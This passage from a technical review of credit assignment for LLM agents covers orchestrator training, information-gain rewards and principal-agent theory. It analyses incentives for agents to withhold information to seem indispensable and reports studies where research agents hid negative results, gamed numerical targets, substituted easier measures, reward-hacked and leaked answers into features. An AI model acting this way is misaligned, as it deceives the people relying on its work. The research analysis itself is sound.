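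The same experiments also tested deleting a message instead of replacing it. Deletion changes what every later agent reads, so it measures the value of having the agent there at all. Compared with replacement, deletion shifts the credit of every alternative message at a given point by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but distorts comparisons between agents. In a three-agent team, the shift averaged about 0.16 in absolute value over 150 problems, though part of that must be sampling noise. On 52 problems where the Reasoner's choice of message clearly affected the result, deleting its message lowered the success rate by only 0.02 on average. A trainer using only deletion might conclude that the Reasoner hardly matters, even though some of its messages were much better than others.

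### Changing one field of a plan

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model as an orchestrator that writes the whole plan for a team of agents as structured text. For each agent, the plan specifies a duty, a model size (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters), and which earlier agents' outputs to read.

COLLATOR trains with GRPO and adds credit for single fields. It takes a plan, makes one of three edits, and runs both versions:

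- It deletes one connection between agents.
- It replaces a specific duty with the generic duty for that role.
- It replaces a model with the next smaller one.

The reward covers correctness, the number of tokens used and the complexity of the plan. The field's credit is the original plan's reward minus the edited plan's. If the original earns 1.8 and the version with a smaller model earns 2.1, the credit is −0.3, and training makes the smaller model more likely in that field. This part of the update changes the probabilities of only the edited words. Larger differences have a larger effect, up to a cap, and the method ignores very small ones. It can reuse the outputs of agents that the edit doesn't affect, which saves computation and keeps the random variation in those outputs the same for both plans.

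On six reasoning and coding benchmarks, COLLATOR averaged 90.7%, compared with 88.5% for the best alternative, a fixed tree of agents. The table shows the effect of the field credit separately, listing accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per task. Tokens from larger models count for more.

| Training | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (algebra) |
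|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 83.1 (2,543) | 93.4 (3,743) | 85.4 (3,013) |
| GRPO and field credit | 84.3 (2,148) | 94.3 (3,362) | 86.2 (2,056) |
| The same, without edits to model size | 84.0 (2,663) | 94.1 (4,363) | 85.8 (3,590) |
| Field credit with twice the weight | 78.4 (2,643) | 87.3 (3,421) | 77.6 (2,491) |

The accuracy gains are small. On AQuA, the gain of 0.8 points is two questions out of 254. The token savings of 10% to 32% are more convincing, but they depend on the edits to model size. Without those edits, the plans used more tokens than plans trained with no field credit. Doubling the weight of the field credit lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, so the weight needs careful tuning. The extra runs increased training tokens by 21.6%.

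All three edits make a plan simpler or make it use fewer resources, so they can show that a connection is unnecessary but not that one is missing. COLLATOR depends on GRPO's comparison of whole plans to identify missing connections.

### Choices that help only together

Testing one field at a time can also miss changes that work only in combination. Suppose a plan with a reward of 0.60 includes a weak researcher whose notes the writer doesn't read. Switching to a better but more expensive researcher lowers the reward to 0.58, because the notes still go unread and the expense rises. Letting the writer read the weak researcher's notes also lowers it to 0.58, because they are misleading. Making both changes raises it to 0.75. The separate effects predict only 0.56, so the interaction adds 0.19. Training on separate credits would discourage both changes.

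In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) prove that interactions between decisions can account for half of the gain available to an orchestrator. Their method, IAPO, credits pairs of decisions as well as single ones, and accepts an update only if fresh rollouts show with high confidence that it helps. In three small test problems, IAPO achieved the best possible gain every time, while the usual objective failed on two. Leaving out the pairs lowered scores by 7 to 17 points on two coding benchmarks. The usual objective still gives the right direction for very small updates, so the problem arises when training changes several decisions substantially at once.

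### Branching over milestones and plans

COLLATOR writes its plan before the work begins, whereas E³-Orch, the orchestrator in *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), plans in stages. It sets a milestone, divides it into subtasks for other agents, reads their results, and then sets the next milestone. During training, it returns to randomly chosen milestones and plans, samples a different decision, and regenerates everything that follows. The alternative is therefore something the orchestrator might have written itself, while COLLATOR's alternative is a prescribed edit. But two sampled plans can differ in many ways, so the credit belongs to the whole plan and not to any one field.

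Each decision receives rewards for cost, completeness and performance, which training normalizes separately before adding them up. The cost reward compares the tokens used after a decision with those used after its alternatives. The completeness reward is 1 if a milestone or plan has all the required fields and can run, and 0 otherwise. For a plan, this means that the subtasks have no circular dependencies, every subtask names an available agent, and the work produces a result. A plan that leaves out an important part of the problem can receive a completeness reward of 1, so only the performance reward can penalize the omission.

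The performance reward depends on how many attempts followed a decision as well as how many succeeded. If k of n attempts succeeded, the reward is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83 and two in four earn 0.92, although the average success rates are 1 and 0.5. The formula limits the reward for a single lucky result, but it hardly distinguishes good decisions from excellent ones. With four attempts, going from no successes to one raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.78, while going from two to four raises it only from 0.92 to 1.00.

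E³-Orch scored higher than every other method on all seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points over the strongest competitor. The ablations used agents with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average scores, with thousands of cost-weighted tokens per task in brackets:

| Training | Mathematics | Simulated household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E³-Orch | 52.3 (6.2) | 66.5 (3.3) | 14.2 (10.4) |
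| Independent rollouts instead of branches | 48.8 (7.8) | 62.3 (4.4) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| Average success as the performance reward | 50.1 (6.5) | 63.2 (3.3) | 12.5 (10.9) |
| No cost reward | 50.6 (11.3) | 65.1 (5.7) | 13.5 (12.9) |

Branching contributed the most to the scores, at 3.5 to 4.2 points. The formula for the performance reward also helped, even though it flattens out at high success rates. Removing the cost reward lowered the scores by only 0.7 to 1.7 points but increased token use by 24% to 82%.

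### Predicting the rerun instead of running it

Some decisions happen too often to test with reruns. An agent that analyses business data may collect hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool output in one session, and a program must repeatedly shorten that text. If the program removes something the agent needs later, the agent calls the tool again, which can use more tokens than the shortening saved.

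TRACER, the method of Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, learns how much of each output to keep. A small neural network predicts how many tool calls the agent will repeat and how many tokens the session will use. TRACER asks it for two predictions, one with the chosen amounts and one in which a single output stays complete. The credit for that output is

credit = value of the tokens saved − predicted extra cost compared with keeping it all

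Suppose an output makes up 20% of a normal session's tokens and TRACER keeps a quarter of it. With the weights used in the experiments, the saving adds 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.045 to the credit. Each repeated call subtracts 0.1, leaving aside its tokens. If the network predicts 0.2 repeated calls, the credit is 0.045 − 0.02 = +0.025, and training shortens such outputs further. If the true number is 0.8, the credit should have been 0.045 − 0.08 = −0.035, and training shortens these outputs when it should keep more of them.

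As a safeguard, TRACER also measures how many more calls the agent makes than in sessions where it kept everything, and divides a penalty evenly among the outputs. This penalty is correct in total but can be too weak to fix a specific error. If calls rise by 50% and there are ten outputs, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 0.01 for each. The needed output in the example would still have a positive credit of 0.015 from these two terms, while the nine harmless decisions would each receive the same penalty. The update also includes the result of the whole session, but this too applies equally to all outputs. To limit the damage further, TRACER ignores the network for the first 20 training sessions and retrains it every five sessions after that.

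The formula also treats a predicted decrease in cost as zero. If an output is useless and the network overestimates the change in cost as often as it underestimates it, only the overestimates count, so on average the output seems worth keeping.

To test the predictions, the team reran sessions from saved points with one output restored in full. The predicted credit had the right sign in 84% of cases. That is better than one might expect from C3's critic, but TRACER's network has an easier task. It predicts repeated calls from features such as an output's size and age, whereas the critic had to assess message quality.

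On 40 held-out business questions, TRACER used 29% to 46% fewer tokens than keeping everything, depending on how it shortened the text. Most of that saving remained without the predicted credit. With summaries, for example, successful sessions used 44% fewer tokens without it and 46% fewer with it. The predicted credit had a larger effect on accuracy, raising it by 2.2 to 4.8 points.

### Becoming indispensable

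If an agent's credit equals the damage its absence would cause, the agent can get more credit by making its absence more damaging. For example, it could withhold information until the last moment or write notes that only it can use. Whether this increases its credit depends on what the trainer replaces.

In a hypothetical team, one agent knows a vital fact and writes two messages. It can share the fact in both messages or only in the second. Sharing it early gives the other agents time to check it.

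| | Shares the fact early | Holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Team's success rate | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Success rate without message 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Success rate without message 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Total credit from deleting each message in turn | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Credit from removing the agent from the start (success rate 0.20) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Credit for message 1 compared with the other option | +0.05 | −0.05 |

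An agent that holds the fact back makes the team do worse, but it gets more than four times as much credit when credit is measured by deleting single messages. Wolpert and Tumer's argument requires the subtracted term to be independent of the agent's behaviour, but here the agent's first message affects how well the team would do without its second. Removing the agent from the start restores that independence, and sharing the fact early then earns more credit than holding it back.

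C3's comparison also favours sharing early, because it runs both versions of the first message to the end and the team does better after the one that shares. An agent cannot earn credit just for being important in general, because C3 compares each message with others the same agent might have written at that point, and the credits across these alternatives average out to zero.

A team can also come to depend on one agent over many training updates. Suppose the other agents stop learning to check facts because one agent always does it. The team's success rate without that agent might fall from 0.60 to 0.30 while its rate with the agent stays at 0.85. The agent's credit, the difference between the two rates, would rise from 0.25 to 0.55 even though the agent works no better than before. Training would still prefer the same actions from that agent, because the same amount is subtracted whichever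 action it takes. But the higher credit would mislead a trainer who used it to decide which agents to keep or how to divide a reward among them.

So far this argument rests on incentives. The experiments with C3, COLLATOR, E³-Orch and TRACER don't report any agent withholding information or making others depend on it to gain credit. There have also been few opportunities to observe this at the level of messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 works collected up to May 2026, and only C3 explicitly estimates the counterfactual credit of a message. COLLATOR and E³-Orch train only the orchestrator, and TRACER trains only the program that shortens the text, so the agents doing the work in these systems couldn't have learned such behaviour from the credit.

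SHARP instructs its search agent to return all related information, even if incomplete. This discourages withholding, but it doesn't change what the reward favours. A trainer could check whether the team is becoming more dependent on an agent by running the team with and without that agent at the beginning and end of training. If the team's performance without the agent has fallen and its performance with the agent hasn't improved, the agent's higher credit doesn't reflect better work.

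## Ablation and information gain in research agents

A research agent proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and draws conclusions. Compared with the tasks described so far, it is harder to tell which of its steps mattered. A profiler shows where a kernel spends its time, but research has no equivalent, and a project may take hours or months to produce a result. Resampling a step would mean repeating every experiment that came after it. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which trains several agents to develop hypotheses together, addresses the further problem that evaluators judge the finished proposal, while training has to credit the work that led to it.

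A failed experiment can also be valuable. Suppose a disease has ten possible causes and an agent rules out nine of them. The nine negative results identify the cause, but the agent would earn no reward for them if it were rewarded only for experiments that confirm their hypothesis.

Researchers had ways to judge such work long before language models. In an ablation, they remove part of a working solution to see what that part contributed. Expected information gain is an estimate, made before an experiment is run, of how much they will learn from it.

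### Switching off parts of a pipeline

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, describe an agent for machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. It builds a pipeline, a program that prepares data, trains a model and makes predictions:

1. The agent searches the web for four suitable models, tests each one and merges the best into a first program.
2. It writes a script that disables or changes two or three parts of the program, one at a time, and scores each version on validation data, which the model did not train on.
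3. It picks the block of code whose change had the largest effect, favouring blocks it has not worked on yet.
4. It tries several changes to that block alone and keeps the best one if the score improves.
5. After four rounds of steps 2 to 4, it combines two programs that it developed in parallel.

In a competition about the passengers of a fictional spaceship, one ablation gave these results:

| Version of the program | Validation accuracy |
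|---|---|
| Complete | 81.96% |
| Without rescaling the numbers | 81.02% |
| Without converting categories to numbers | 78.86% |
| Without filling in missing values | 81.96% |

In its summary, the agent named the conversion of categories as the most important part. But the damage from removing a part differs from the gain from improving it, just as a kernel's share of the running time differs from how much faster it could run. According to the log, the version without the conversion used 7 input features instead of 26, so the drop of 3.1 points measures the value of the lost data, not how much a better conversion would add. A better way of filling in missing values might help even though removing the current one changed nothing.

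MLE-STAR was run three times on each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it won medals in 43.9% of runs, compared with 25.8% for AIDE, an earlier agent, using the same model. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR won medals in 63.6% of runs.

It is unclear how much the ablation step contributed. The paper's main component tests vary the language model and the way programs are combined, but keep the ablation step. Without combining programs, MLE-STAR's medal rate was 37.9%. AIDE submitted a valid entry in only 78.8% of runs, compared with 95.5% for MLE-STAR. Among valid entries, the medal rate is about 33% for AIDE and 40% for MLE-STAR without combining programs. Web search may account for some of the remaining gap, since AIDE mostly used an image model from 2015 while MLE-STAR found newer ones. Nam and colleagues suggest that the ablations explain why the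 largest improvements came early, but most searches find the easy improvements first.

MLE-STAR uses ablation only to steer its search and doesn't train the language model on the results. Using the measured effects as a training reward would risk rewarding data leakage. In one of the paper's tests, run without a check for leaks, the agent built input features from the answers it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while accuracy on the test data fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. An ablation on the validation data would probably have ranked those features among the most important parts of the program.

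Later systems also use ablation mainly as a guide. *MARS* (2026) compares each new solution with the best one so far to work out which change made the difference. *AblateCell* (2026) reproduces published computer models of cells, then ablates them to find the components that matter. *AEL* (2026) comes closer to using ablation as a training signal. It can give an agent's planner, tools and memory each a difference reward, which makes up half of that module's total reward, but its main version gives each module a third of the credit. COLLATOR, from the previous section, does train on ablations, but it ablates the fields in a team's plan rather than a research project.

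### Expected information gain

Ablation needs a working solution to take apart. Early in a project there may be only competing hypotheses, and the question is which experiment to run. Expected information gain measures how much an experiment x should reduce the uncertainty H:

EIG(x) = H before the experiment − average H after it

With n equally likely hypotheses, the entropy H is log₂ n bits, so eight hypotheses give 3 bits. Suppose an experiment would be positive under four of them and negative under the other four. Either result leaves four hypotheses, or 2 bits, so the information gain is 1 bit whether the result is positive or negative.

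Another experiment would come out positive under only one hypothesis. It has a 1/8 chance of identifying that hypothesis, for a gain of 3 bits, and a 7/8 chance of leaving seven hypotheses, for a gain of 0.19 bits. The expected gain is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits. Halving the list with each experiment finds the right hypothesis in three, while testing one hypothesis at a time takes 4.4 experiments on average.

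*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) uses expected information gain as a training reward for the game Twenty Questions. For each question the model generates, GPT-5 estimates how likely the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" would be for each of 200 animals. A program then calculates the expected gain from these estimates.

Rewarding the model for the expected gain, instead of what it learned, removes luck from the reward. In the example above, the weaker experiment occasionally yields 3 bits, which would wrongly make it look better than the stronger one. Rewarding expected gain trained better models in three of the four categories tested (animals, plants and countries), but not in celebrities. The trained model also doesn't need to calculate the gain during play. It took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for a method that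 does.

Kriz and colleagues also trained a version on medical Twenty Questions and tested it in simulated consultations. It asked a patient five questions, and GPT-5 made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains are four and five cases, so they could be due to chance.

Rewarding information gain doesn't teach an agent when to stop asking questions. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) treats stopping as a separate skill. It adds a small penalty for each question and a large reward for a correct guess.

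### Rewarding each search

When a trainer knows the correct answer, it can measure progress towards that answer directly. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, use this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their method, IGPO, gives turn t the reward

r(t) = p(correct answer after turn t) − p(correct answer after turn t − 1)

A program finds p by appending the correct answer to everything the agent has written and read so far, then taking the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. This requires no extra rollouts. The final turn earns a word-overlap F1 score, as in CARL.

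Suppose three searches move p, the model's confidence in the correct answer, from 0.10 to 0.15, then to 0.60 and then to 0.55. The agent earns +0.05, +0.45 and −0.05 for them, which add up to the overall change of 0.45. It therefore cannot earn more by losing confidence and regaining it. Before normalization, a rollout's total reward is its F1 score plus the model's final confidence minus its starting confidence, which is constant for a given question.

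The table gives average F1 scores on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The smaller model gained more, probably because it more often fails every attempt at a question, which leaves GRPO with no successful attempt to compare with the failures. The middle row shows only that training on the reward did not collapse in these runs, though Wang and colleagues conclude from it that the reward is not subject to hacking.

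Other papers adapt the information-gain signal. *A²TGPO* (2026) compares each turn's gain with the gains of turns at the same position in other rollouts, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain to choose which rollouts to continue. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards a good search even if the agent makes a reasoning error afterwards. A search that returned a song instead of the magazine in question received a reward of −0.915.

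### Scientific tasks

*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to test hypotheses on real scientific data. Each task has a hidden graph of required steps, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking the fit. A program accepts a turn if the turn's output provides evidence for exactly one step whose prerequisites are complete. With N required steps, each accepted step earns a reward of 1/(N + 1). The final submission earns the same amount, but only after all the steps are complete.

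On DataSciBench, a data-analysis benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded on 46.8% of tasks after learning from examples. Further training with GRPO raised this to 49.5%, and training with the step rewards raised it to 56.3%. The gain did not carry over to every kind of analysis. On business data, the model trained with step rewards scored 17.8%, while a specialized 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.9%.

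This reward doesn't measure information gain. An agent gets as much reward for inspecting the data as for running the test that settles the hypothesis. It gets none for a sound analysis that differs from the hidden graph, or for a failed attempt that saves later work. Xu and colleagues call the accepted steps a proxy for scientific quality.

Some scientific systems use information gain to choose experiments rather than to train a model. *ATLAS* (2026) tries to work out how a simulated agent learns. It designs experiments on which its candidate explanations disagree most. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) weighs a hypothesis's expected yield against what testing it would reveal about the underlying principle.

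### The need for a known answer

IGPO requires a known correct answer to every training question, and open research questions don't have one. The method from Kriz and colleagues needs only a list of hypotheses and an estimate of what each one predicts, but the list determines what counts as informative. They trained one model on a list of 100 mammals and then had it guess animals of all kinds. During training, "Is it a mammal?" earned about zero reward because every animal on the list was a mammal. The model did worse on other animals than it had before training. A research agent would likewise earn nothing for an experiment that revealed a cause missing from the list.

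*InfoPO* instead credits turns whose feedback changes what the agent does next, but a change is not necessarily progress. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tested a simple rule that rewarded agents in household tasks for any action that had an effect. The agents soon spent a larger share of their actions looking around, checking what they carried and examining objects. After training, they solved 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms and 5.2% in new ones, about the same as before.

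### Confidence without evidence

IGPO's reward depends on the model's confidence, which can rise without new evidence because the scored text includes the agent's own reasoning. If an agent guesses the right answer from memory and its confidence in that answer goes from 0.2 to 0.9, the turn earns 0.7 even if the search found nothing. A wrong guess would usually lower the reward, so the reward encourages guessing where memory is reliable, which is of little use on questions nobody has answered yet.

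*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) removes this incentive by showing a frozen copy of the model only the evidence and measuring that copy's confidence. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an F1 score of 51.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, compared with GRPO's best score of 43.0%. The comparison used groups of only two rollouts, which severely handicaps GRPO.

Even this stricter signal is only loosely related to correct answers. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer still earned about half as much information gain as correct ones (2.10 compared with 4.06). During the second half of training, F1 rose from 43.2% to 51.8%, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. The reward for the final answer was based on F1, so the information-gain reward may not have caused the drop in exactly correct answers.

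Another remedy is to compare the agent's conclusion with and without a search's results. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) estimates how reliable the conclusion is in each case and credits the search with the difference. A search that returns only what the agent already knew earns about zero. *Dr. Free* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that writes training questions. For questions that need several facts, the reward depends on how much more likely the answer is given the full evidence than given the best shortcut, such as reading a single passage.

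Agents can also accept a repeated claim without finding the evidence for it. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three search agents on questions where some pages repeated a wrong answer. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of attempts when there was one such page, but in only 20% to 31% when there were eight, because the repeated claim filled the top search results and the agents stopped early. Information-gain rewards may do little to prevent this. Repeated claims in ordinary training questions are usually true, so an agent earns most of the reward from the first few pages and almost nothing more for finding the original source.

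### Informative about the wrong thing

An experiment can yield a lot of information without helping anyone decide what to do. Suppose treatment X works under seven of the eight hypotheses in the earlier example, and treatment Y works only under the eighth. Without an experiment, a doctor would choose X and be right with probability 7/8. Splitting the hypotheses 4 and 4 never changes this choice, because X remains the better option in both groups. An experiment that isolates the eighth hypothesis makes the choice right every time, but it yields 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for the even split. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore treats information gain as an intermediate objective and recommends reporting which decision each observation changed.

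A reward for information gain can also favour easy questions about minor details. Finding out which of eight equally likely suppliers made a chemical is worth 3 bits, while finding out whether a drug works is worth at most 1. A trainer can avoid this by measuring only uncertainty about whether the drug works, but then someone has to decide in advance what matters.

Rewarding an agent only for immediate information gain discourages preparation, such as building an instrument. Kriz and colleagues tested this in a task where an agent first had to collect background information that revealed nothing by itself. Agents identified diseases much better when the reward for a decision also included the information gain from the next step.

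Partial credit can have a similar effect. In *TRACE* (2026), agents look for the part of a dataset that drives a result, and sometimes they must describe that part along two dimensions. Agents trained only with partial credit never gave a complete answer in the two-dimensional cases. Adding a reward for complete answers raised their success rate in those cases to 27%, but their success rate on data with no signal fell from 64% to 49%.

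### Do research agents avoid the hard part?

Several studies from 2026 describe agents that skipped or replaced difficult parts of research assignments. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents had to organize a whole analysis with minimal guidance. Only the first and last stages appeared in every trial. The agents merged the stages in between or replaced them with simpler, less accurate versions.

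*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 100 research tasks and found agents substituting an easier measure for the required one and hiding negative results. On the 30 tasks with a numerical target, agents improved the number without doing the work it was supposed to measure. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, agents often noticed that they had not met a requirement but reported the shortfall instead of fixing it, although they had no time limit and could retry up to five times.

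Other agents did work on the main problem but moved towards routine improvements. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents in its experiments began with varied ideas, then settled into tuning numerical settings and combining models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled the engineering but struggled to find a new approach after experiments disproved their hypotheses.

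These findings come largely from researchers reading logs, so it is hard to tell whether agents avoided the difficult work or couldn't do it. An agent that can't do the middle of an analysis leaves much the same record as one that could but chose something easier. A better test would give agents the difficult part by itself. If they can do it in isolation but skip it in the full assignment, the problem is how they choose their work. The studies also don't show that training on outcomes caused the behaviour.

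Working on an easier problem can also be good research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) encourages its agents to try simpler or seemingly unrelated problems that might unblock the main one. It also has them check for reward hacking, since they often pursued shallow rewards that had little to do with scientific progress. Rewarding agents for time spent on the main difficulty would penalize useful detours as well as shallow ones. To tell them apart, a trainer would have to check whether the agent returned to the main problem and used what it had learned.

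## What theory says about paying for effort as well as results

Employers also have to decide whether to pay for results alone or for signs of useful work as well. Economists study this choice with principal-agent models, in which a principal (the employer) sets the pay and an agent (the worker) decides how to spend effort that the principal cannot see. Their findings, together with a theorem from reinforcement learning, help explain when a process-attribution reward should work and when it can backfire.

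### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) ask what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a school that considers paying teachers according to their students' scores on tests that cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

As a worked example with invented numbers, suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills and t₂ hours on thinking skills, at a personal cost of

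C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 15(t₁ + t₂)

The last term is the satisfaction of teaching, which means the teacher does some work without a bonus. Because of the product t₁t₂, each hour on one task is more tiring the more time the teacher spends on the other. If the school pays a bonus α per hour of basic skills, the teacher works until one more hour of basic skills costs exactly α and one more hour of thinking skills costs nothing:

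t₁ + ½t₂ − 15 = α

t₂ + ½t₁ − 15 = 0

The table gives the solutions for three bonuses. The net gain is the value of the lessons minus the teacher's cost. It excludes the bonus, which only moves money from one side to the other.

| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking skills | Net gain if every hour is worth 6 | Net gain if an hour of thinking skills is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
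| 0 | 10 | 10 | 270 | 330 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 276 | 324 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 270 | 306 |

The bonus makes the teacher work longer in total, but every two hours added to basic skills take one hour from thinking skills. If the school measures basic skills without error, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes α = B₁ − ½B₂ in this example, where B₁ is the value of an hour on basic skills and B₂ is the value of an hour on thinking skills. If both values are 6, the best bonus is 3. Raising the value of thinking skills to 12 reduces the best bonus to zero, even though the school can measure basic skills perfectly and wants more of them.

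The shift is more extreme if the teacher cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided between tasks. The teacher then spends all the time on whichever task pays more, so even a tiny bonus for basic skills leaves no time for thinking skills. For this case, Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. Their example is a building contractor whose attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure, while finishing on time is easy to measure. They assume that the contractor will do some work without a bonus.

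Tasks can also support each other. If teaching basic skills made thinking skills easier to teach, the product term in the cost would be negative, and a bonus for one would increase the time spent on both. So rewarding an agent for working on the slowest part of a program need not harm the qualities the reward leaves out, but it does if they compete with that work for the agent's limited turns and tokens.

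Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent has a fixed amount of effort and behaves as if it maximized a mixture of the reward and the trainer's real aims. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the reward covers only one of them, and the mixture gives the covered quality a weight of 1 and the other a weight of ½. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality. Total quality is then about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

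Wang and Huang conclude that agents will always neglect qualities that the evaluation omits. But they assume a fixed budget of effort, which almost guarantees this conclusion because no reward can increase total effort. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents receive more tools. If each tool and each pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 20 tools need 210. But the number of missing checks doesn't measure how much they matter.

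### The case for an extra signal

The main theoretical argument for measuring effort is the informativeness principle. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. In a Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) restated the principle by saying that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it gives information about the agent's action that the result doesn't.

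The lecture illustrates this with insurance. Suppose a homeowner can prevent break-ins but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence of carelessness, and the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence. The policy should therefore make the owner pay a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss in full.

The principle applies to the program from the beginning of this reference, with its slow part A and minor part B. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent achieves a large speedup in 40% of attempts if it works on A and in 10% if it works on B. Whether or not the attempt succeeds, a profile has a 90% chance of correctly identifying which part the agent worked on. In Holmström's model, pay depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the agent worked on A divided by its probability if the agent worked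 on B. A ratio above 1 earns a bonus, and a ratio below 1 leads to a deduction.

| Observation | Probability after work on A | Probability after work on B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, no profile available | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Failure, profile points to A | 0.54 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| Failure, profile points to B | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Success, no profile available | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
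| Success, profile points to B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

When the reward uses the profile, a failed attempt on the right part, A, earns a bonus instead of the deduction that every failure would otherwise bring. The reward in *Dr. Kernel* lacks this benefit because it counts profile share only when the kernel is correct.

The principle doesn't carry over directly to trained models because it depends on the worker's dislike of risk. If pay depends partly on luck, an employer has to pay a risk-averse worker extra for the uncertainty, and a better signal reduces that cost. A worker who cares only about average pay could pay the employer a fixed fee and keep the whole result, and would then choose the right effort without supervision. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring such a worker. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it resembles the case in which the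 extra signal has no value.

The signal can still make training more efficient by reducing the noise in each update. Unlike an employer, a trainer can usually read every action in a log, and only lacks a way to measure how much each one contributed.

Paying for an informative signal can do harm when a job has several parts. Holmström warns that comparing colleagues may reveal their effort but discourage them from cooperating. A principal therefore needs to know what else the agent could do to raise a signal before paying for it.

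### Cheaper ways to raise the same score

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study an evaluator who sees only features, not the effort behind them, when several kinds of effort can raise those features. In their example, a teacher wants a student to study but sees only the student's test and homework scores. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the test score, and copying raises only the homework score.

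Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the other score only. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If the teacher adds the two scores together, the student will study, because an hour of studying is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 3. If points accumulate at a constant rate, the student will study whenever the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

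Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. The student can get the same scores from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the other 20 minutes to raise them further. No choice of weights can make studying worthwhile. A more complicated grading rule wouldn't help either, as long as higher scores never lower the grade.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. For each kind of effort, they calculate the smallest total effort that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of that kind. The result is at most 1, because any effort can replace itself. If it is less than 1, no rule of this type can induce the agent to make that kind of effort. If it is 1, no smaller amount of effort can replace the unit, and some weighted sum of the features will induce the agent to make it. They also prove that if any rule can produce a desired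 mix of efforts, a weighted sum can too, and an efficient algorithm can find the weights.

A trainer therefore cannot fix a reward by changing the weights on its components if shortcuts raise all of them with less effort than real work does. The trainer needs another measurement that the shortcuts don't raise, such as the time saved in the slowest part of the original program.

Changing the weight can help with the profile-share reward, because the theorem's assumption that effort never lowers a feature doesn't hold there. Replacing fast library code with slower code raises the share but lowers the speedup. In the earlier kernel example, the 7 ms program would have ranked above the 8 ms one if the share had a weight below about 0.21, which is the 7 ms program's lead in speedup divided by its deficit in share.

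But a lower weight also makes the hard part less attractive. With a weight of 0.2, the ambitious kernel from the earlier calculation would have to work 84% of the time to break even, compared with 65% at full weight and 91% without the share reward.

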